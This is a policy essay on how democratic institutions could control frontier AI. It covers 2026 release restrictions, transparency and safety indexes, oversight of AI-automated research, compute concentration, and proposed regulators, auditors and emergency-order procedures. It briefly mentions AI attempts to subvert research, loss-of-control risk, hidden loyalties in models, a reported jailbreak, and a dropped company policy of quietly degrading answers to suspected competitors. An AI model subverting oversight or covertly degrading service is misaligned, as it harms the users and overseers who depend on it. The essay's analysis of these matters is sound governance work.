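| 26 June | OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Government request |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra in stages after a delay | Company framework |
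| November | OpenAI limits a cybersecurity model to vetted users | Company decision |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its newest model by six weeks | Company decision |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports the November limit on OpenAI's cybersecurity model. One could leave this limit out because it concerns a specialised product.

The June order is the hardest case to code. If it counts as statutory, one limit in six (17%) rests on statute. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), an entry in a public database of government measures, classifies the order as an export ban by the executive branch. The entry records who acted and how, but not whether the law allowed it.

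Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible. Transformer objected that officials had used export law for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Mayer Brown adds that the law defines "technology" by whether it is needed to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter didn't name any controlled item for which the models were needed. No court settled the question. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach forbidden users. His explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, doesn't concede that the department lacked the power to impose the controls.

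The limit on access to GPT-5.6 is easier to classify, although it closely resembled licensing in practice. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company limited the preview at the government's request. Officials would have to cite a statute to call the limit statutory, and the June executive order doesn't supply one.

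GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the model under its own framework, then offered it to businesses first so that they could fix their weaknesses. California has required large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks since January 2026, but that law was probably not the reason for the delay, because OpenAI wrote the threshold and could have changed it.

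These choices make a large difference to the answer:

| Coding choice | Share resting on statute |
|---|---|
| Count the June order | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Reject the June order's legal basis | 0 of 6 |
| Count the June order and GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Count only limits that the government sought | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Add three secret government requests | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The last row is hypothetical, because VandeHei gave no number for the models that officials had reportedly rejected or pulled back.

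None of the limits rested on a law that Congress had written for frontier models, under any coding. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also found in June that officials were relying on existing powers and informal coordination instead of dedicated legislation.

The share is misleading without the number of limits, because voluntary caution lowers it. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without delay, the share would have risen from one in six to one in four, but the public would have been no better protected. The number of limits the government seeks is a better sign of its growing influence. The two it sought in June appear to be the first of their kind.

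A published rule would make the next case easier to classify. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could list frontier models in a temporary category of its export regulations, so that every developer would know what level of ability worried the government. The limit would still depend on export law, but companies could read the standard in advance and challenge it in court. A federal statute on frontier models would change this indicator more clearly, if officials used it instead of making private requests.

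### What do the transparency and safety scores show?

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models are like and how people use them. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored lowest, with 14 each.

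The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 of 2023. (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, gives 40.) Much of the fall may reflect changes to the index rather than greater secrecy. The researchers changed the questions and demanded more useful answers to some of them. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would have been about 50, so adding them may account for roughly half of the fall.

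Other results are more worrying. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. A legislature that wanted these facts would have to demand them or rely on leaks. Scores also fell by 14 points at OpenAI and 29 at Meta, which had been the two most open of the six companies scored in all three editions.

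The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its Safety Index. The experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey of the companies. They considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's disputes and releases. The institute then averaged the grades on the scale American universities use, where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

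| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its lower grade could reflect a minor change of opinion on the panel. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is too large to explain this way. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody else can repeat the calculation.

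The reviewers' comments are more informative about control than their grades. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. If outsiders can't identify who can stop a release, a legislature will struggle to hold that person responsible.

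Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Safety Index as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a lasting alternative. Anthropic's delay in November is some evidence against this, although the company could have chosen not to wait. It had weakened its pledge to pause, but still held back a model because its tools for detecting misuse weren't good enough, and said it might wait beyond January.

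Neither index measures public control directly. A lab could score 100 for transparency by explaining its decisions in detail, even if no voter or official could change them.

### How much of the research do people still understand?

As AI takes over more of a lab's research, fewer people can notice a problem, refuse to continue or warn a regulator. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk as an "oversight gap" between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it, since AI systems leave detailed logs and may be cheaper to monitor than human researchers.

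The paper proposes 14 measures, which fall into three broad groups:

- How much research AI does: examples are how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a lab employs, and how its spending is split between computing and people.
- How fast AI improves: tests of research skill can show whether work on safety is keeping up with work on making models more capable.
- How well people oversee the work: a lab can record which important decisions AI makes, what it may do without permission, how many of its errors people miss, and how often it tries to subvert the research.

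Chan and Padarath's group recommend using several measures together, because each can mislead on its own. For example, if a lab gave AI more important decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry totals. Companies would find this easier to accept, but a total could hide one lab that had moved far ahead of the rest.

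Some labs now publish figures of this kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development in August, including 26% that it led while a person supervised and approved the results. OpenAI has published figures on how quickly its researchers run experiments and how often they have to step in. Neither company has said what figures would make it slow down.

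A person can approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, as examiners question a doctoral student, and that those people answer without using AI. If nobody on the team could explain the work, the lab would pause it and any release that depended on it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

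These audits would give legislators a result they could understand without learning to read the code, and the threshold that the labs' figures lack. But no frontier lab has made them a condition of continuing its work, and they would measure only whether a few people inside the company understood it. One AI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues doubted that any fixed limit could work, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

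In related experiments, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models, and it will try waiting two weeks before using a new model to train later ones. The length of this wait would be a good indicator if other labs did the same and published the dates, because outsiders could then compare it across companies and over time.

### How concentrated are chips, computing and models?

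The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the market for AI models. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales, so the index for AI chips is at least 83², or about 6,900. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated.

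The same calculation is less clear for computing power. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google equally split the two-thirds share that Stead and Hobbs report, they would contribute about 1,500 to the index. The true figure is higher, because their shares are probably unequal and other companies also add to the index.

Models are harder to monopolise. On 1 September the four highest-ranked models on an independent index were closed, but the next four had public weights. Mozilla estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla supports open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's four months. It also found that the length of task models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which suggests the gap is shrinking.

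The narrow gap between open and closed models strengthens one of the five abilities and weakens another. Customers and governments can replace a closed model more easily, which limits what any one lab can demand. But a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation has only a few months before someone may publish a similar model that nobody can recall.

Concentration in chips is similarly ambiguous. A government can watch or restrict a handful of suppliers more easily than hundreds, so Nvidia's dominance may help officials limit a training run. It also makes them dependent on Nvidia for their own computing. The 83% figure therefore shows where control could be exercised, but learning who exercises it would require looking at what officials and suppliers do.

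### Which alarms might be false?

Secrecy can be a sensible response to a threat. The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research would score badly on several of these indicators, because no known statute authorized it and it stayed secret for months. But publishing the weaknesses before banks and other companies had replaced their codes could have helped criminals and foreign spies. VandeHei, who revealed much of the story, thought the cooperation between officials and labs looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

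Two useful indicators are how long a secret lasts and whether anyone outside the executive branch knows it. The labs and the NSA warned the public in December, which makes this secret easier to defend. The reported rejection of several models is harder to judge because officials have not explained it, and VandeHei did not know why they kept such reviews quiet. The secrecy would be less worrying if officials had briefed the intelligence committees at the time, even if the public never learned the details.

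A lack of legislation may also be what voters wanted. In 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and the party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The absence of a federal AI law in 2025 therefore reflected the election result rather than a loss of government control.

That explanation became weaker after the midterms. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. If the House passes nothing on frontier models by the end of 2027, voters' preferences will be a poor explanation, unless polls show that the public has changed its mind.

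## Who should control frontier AI, and through which institutions?

Most detailed plans for governing frontier AI would have outsiders test a lab's strongest models. They differ on who should test them and on whether anyone but the lab should be able to stop a release. The strongest argument is for a regulator that Congress creates and courts can overrule, though other bodies would still need to watch it.

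### Private governance with outside verification

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, warns against letting the government monopolise frontier AI. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he criticised the classified review that President Trump had just ordered. He feared that officials would test models the public has never heard of against standards nobody may disclose, which he said would endanger civil liberties whoever was president.

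Ball also expects secrecy to produce worse decisions. He compares a society to a computer with millions of processors, since its members are all working out how to live with each new AI ability. Congress can draw on what they learn if the process is public. A closed review relies on a few officials, and Ball guessed that three-quarters of those involved knew little about frontier AI.

He would give much of the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine models and certify labs' safety practices. Such a body could have judged whether the jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious before anyone withdrew the model. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires audits of frontier labs, and Connecticut and Virginia have authorised studies or pilot schemes.

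Hardly any of these organisations exist yet, and a lab that picks its own verifier can pick a lenient one. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) finds no healthy market for verification and proposes that the government do all the examining at first. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, which gives him an interest in the outcome. But he supports a federal law rather than leaving labs to themselves, and he took the job partly because he thinks the most important decisions will increasingly concern internal deployment, which rules triggered by a public release don't cover.

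### Security agencies in the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for a national security takeover in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought superhuman AI would soon determine who had military power, that the labs' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China, and that no start-up could handle such a technology. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. The United States had no such project in December 2026, although the NSA had gained a role that few expected in 2024.

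The present, more modest argument for the NSA is that it has skills other agencies lack and that some tests have to stay secret. But a civilian regulator could borrow those skills. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would direct the security agencies to lend staff and data to the Commerce Department's testers and give them access to classified computers.

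This would be hard. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary that shares the proposal's title, points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't exist in usable form. If building them took years, the NSA would remain the only serious tester of models' hacking skills in the meantime. That is a reason to let it run those tests now, with a date by which Congress must decide whether to continue them.

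### A regulator created by Congress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if built badly. He supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to require testing by a qualified third party and to let the government block models that fail. He wants checks on both governments and companies, since AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

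His company published a legislative proposal with the essay. It covers four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. OpenAI and ARI have proposed similar laws, but the three plans differ over who has final authority.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2026) | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Commerce Department's testers, before release | At least one independent evaluator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones |
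| Who can stop a release | The lab | An agency, possibly only through a court | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Internal use | Periodic outside assessments | Covered in the lab's risk reports | Same standards as public use |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overridden | Kept, unless federal law is at least as strong | Kept where they are stricter |

OpenAI wrote that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation, yet its plan would let each developer decide whether to release a model. Government testers could recommend changes but not require them, and if they missed their deadline, the lab could go ahead without penalty. Khan notes that the testing requirement would therefore bind labs only to the extent that the testers had enough staff. Such a law would help Congress learn about models but do little to help it stop them.

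Khan's other main worry is timing. Congress could override state laws in a day, while the tests for loss of control and self-improving AI may take years to develop. If Congress overrode the state laws before those tests were ready, nobody would be enforcing much.

A regulator could also protect the companies it regulates. Testing costs money, and Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that start-ups would reach just as they caught up with the leaders. ARI tries to limit this problem by covering only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A firm that can afford such a training run can probably afford an audit too. The leading labs know the most, so a more likely problem is that they would persuade the regulator to adopt their own practices as the standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal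 Framework* found that state legislatures had passed modest measures that mirror what the industry already does, while stricter bills failed.

### Wide distribution

Others want frontier AI spread widely rather than controlled by either a company or an agency. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that a few private labs now decide who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained, but that did not address Konwinski's objection that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

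He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, advanced models, and public and charitable money. He expects a larger number of independent researchers to find more mistakes, as they have in medicine and aviation. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders worry about corporate power for similar reasons. In their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*, they argue for public AI, models that governments develop as an alternative to those of large companies.

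Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, and this drawback matters most for biological weapons, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. A commons could avoid the problem by keeping its most dangerous models on its own computers, but someone would then have to decide who could use them. Konwinski doesn't propose a way to choose that person. He accepts that a commons couldn't match the budgets of the largest labs, so it would check their power without replacing it.

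### One public project, with safeguards

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A single project would end the race between labs and could have better security than any of them. But whoever ran it would have no rival, so a bad leader or a bad decision would do more damage.

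If a government did set up such a project, these safeguards would address the main ways it could escape control:

- **Expiry.** The law that creates the project lapses after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Unlike a private lab, a public project can't continue without legal authority.
- **Money.** Anything the project earns goes to the treasury, and it spends only what legislators vote for. Otherwise it could pay for itself and ignore them.
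- **Equal access.** Legislators, courts and auditors can use models as capable as those the project's leaders use. Amodei proposes a similar right for anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government.
- **Lawful models.** Developers train the models to refuse illegal orders, and a separate team looks for hidden loyalties to the project's leaders. For autonomous weapons, Amodei suggests letting judges or a legal panel control an off switch.
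- **A reserve.** Some companies keep the staff and computers to take over the work. This would give up part of the security that a monopoly was meant to provide.

These safeguards all depend on people outside the project being able to enforce them when its leaders least want to comply. They would need to be working before the project had a large lead, but a government that centralised AI in a crisis would be tempted to postpone them. A regulator overseeing several labs therefore looks safer than a single project, unless competition becomes the main danger.

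### Which institutions would restore control?

Congress could add most of the following institutions to any of these arrangements.

| Institution | Ability it restores | Main cost | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | Know, decide | Labs may tune models to score just below them | Labs supply most of the expertise behind them |
| Cleared committee with technical staff | Know, decide | Salaries, and more people with secrets | Members adopt the agency's aims |
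| Inspector general | Know | Reports usually come after the event | The president dismisses the inspector |
| Fast judicial review | Reverse | Judges decide technical questions in days | Judges defer to evidence they can't check |
| Expiry dates for emergency orders | Reverse | A danger may outlast the order | Officials renew orders by habit |
| Whistleblower protection | Know | Some false alarms and leaks | Managers control the reporting channel |
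| Outside auditors | Know | Fees, delay and access to secrets | Auditors want repeat business |

Most of the seven give elected governments more information or let them undo more. The power to stop a model has to come from the statute itself, and none of them lets voters replace a lab's executives.

**Thresholds.** A regulator can publish the level of ability at which it will act and still keep its test questions secret. The current proposals also include computing thresholds, such as ARI's 10²⁶ operations or the 10²⁵ Anthropic suggests, but these only determine which companies the law covers. ARI and Anthropic both expect computing power to become a worse guide as training methods improve, and would consider measuring abilities instead. ARI would also bar the regulator from accepting a lower margin of safety than it had required before. This would stop labs from weakening the standard through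 lobbying, but it would make an early mistake harder to correct.

**A committee with its own experts.** Congress had independent technical advice from its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost roughly $20 million a year, until it closed the office in 1995. A committee overseeing frontier AI could employ a smaller team with security clearances to read the classified test results and question the people who ran the tests. Such a committee could come to favour the programme it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Congress could reduce that risk by reserving seats for members of the commerce and judiciary committees and by limiting how long anyone serves. But senators have needed about four years to learn the basics of intelligence, so short terms would waste much of what they learned.

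Congress could require the NSA's inspector general, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, to recheck a sample of the agency's model assessments each year and report whether officials had applied the same threshold to every lab. This would be cheap and would help to detect favouritism. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

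Judicial review and expiry dates work best together. With an expiry date alone, renewal can become routine. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Judicial review alone may come too late to matter. Export law is a poor model, since Moloney (2025) finds that the Commerce Department's blacklisting decisions often lack transparency and face limited review by courts. But secrecy isn't a good reason to avoid judicial review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) set out protections for classified information that officials give to courts in export cases. The lab should also be able to argue its side, since the secret surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records after hearing only from the government.

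**Whistleblowers.** Anthropic would require labs to have anonymous complaint channels, forbid retaliation, and ban contracts that stop staff or contractors from going to the government. A channel inside the company isn't enough, because managers may be the first to learn of a complaint about themselves. People who work on classified tests would also need a lawful way to reach the congressional committee. Otherwise they could only keep quiet or leak, as Edward Snowden did.

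**Auditors.** Anthropic calls the search for a lenient auditor "evaluator shopping", and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones in important cases. A shared industry fund could pay them. Under ARI's plan, each lab would eventually have two accredited verifiers for every type of risk, one chosen by the lab and one by the government. Officials would still do some examinations themselves to maintain their skills. The scope of the audits matters under either plan. Khan points out that checking whether a lab follows its own safety framework can't show that the framework is adequate, or that the lab's public report left out nothing important.

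### Would outside assessors improve the June order?

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres to check the NSA's assessments. The government already does something similar when it buys cloud services. Outside assessors examine the product, and an agency authorises it.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that these centres would be independent because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI labs. They also have secure buildings and suitable staff. Checking would take up some of the 30-day review, but much less than having the government build a new organisation.

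This solves only half of the problem, because the centres would have little reason to favour OpenAI but some reason not to embarrass the NSA. The centres in the plan work for the defence department, which includes the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes such centres as dependent on federal support and as having, by definition, a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them.

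A second assessor with a different sponsor would help. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, called for a research centre attached to the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for technical staff. If the two centres disagreed about a model, officials would have to explain which one they believed, at least to the cleared committee.

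The plan's published criteria for trusted partners would be easier to introduce. They would be based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid, which would make favouritism harder to hide. But large firms would probably lobby for criteria written to fit them.

### The order of 12 June under a statute

Suppose Congress had passed ARI's version of emergency powers before June 2026. Under it, an emergency order takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. If the government asks, the order stays in force while the court considers the request, up to a fixed limit. ARI doesn't set the limit, so assume 14 days, the usual maximum for a federal restraining order issued without hearing the other side. Suppose also that officials must give written reasons and tell a cleared congressional committee within 24 hours.

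| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | The Commerce Department's testers | Reproduce the jailbreak and compare Fable 5 with other public models |
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The commerce secretary | Orders Anthropic to suspend the model and gives it the evidence |
| Saturday, 5:21 p.m. | The secretary's office | Briefs the committee and the department's inspector general |
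| Monday 15 June, 5:21 p.m. | Government lawyers | File for an extension, or the order lapses |
| Monday 29 June, 5:21 p.m. | A federal judge | Rules by now, or the order lapses |
| Afterwards | An appeals court and the inspector general | Review the ruling and the officials' conduct |

To keep the order in force, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said the department's AI testers make such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to.

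A judge could have compared these accounts. If the jailbreak did help people build a cyberweapon, the judge would probably have upheld the order. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, as Anthropic claimed, officials would have struggled to show that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented severe harm. Anthropic's proposal would also require equally capable models to meet the same standard, so under it officials might have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or drop the case.

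The statute would also have changed the legal question. In June the government had to treat a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot as an export of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, partly because the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Under the statute, a judge could have asked whether the model was dangerous, regardless of its users' nationality. Anthropic's foreign employees could have kept using the model to fix the problem.

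The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Under the statute, the two sides could also have put those commitments in a court order, with the sensitive parts sealed. Other labs would then have had some idea of what officials expected from them.

Much would have stayed the same. Fable 5 would still have gone offline on Friday evening, and customers such as Legion LegalTech would have lost it for at least the weekend. If the judge hadn't ruled, the suspension could have lasted 17 days, only one day less than it did. Unless the court appointed its own experts, it would have depended on the same ones, the government's and Anthropic's. A judge with little time and a warning about national security might have deferred to the officials.

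Another of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would have limited the officials more. An agency could act only on specific violations, such as an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the risk. Officials couldn't have acted on a tip from Amazon three days after the launch until an evaluator confirmed it. That would protect a lab from a hostile administration, but it could delay action by days in a real emergency. ARI's 72 hours seem a better compromise, because officials can act first and must then justify themselves quickly.

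The largest gap in the statute is that officials could avoid it by asking labs to act instead of ordering them to, as they did with GPT-5.6. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process, and a statute would add another tool. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring officials to tell the cleared committee about each request, similar to the duty to report covert action. It could also require labs to report the same requests separately, so that neither side could easily leave one out.
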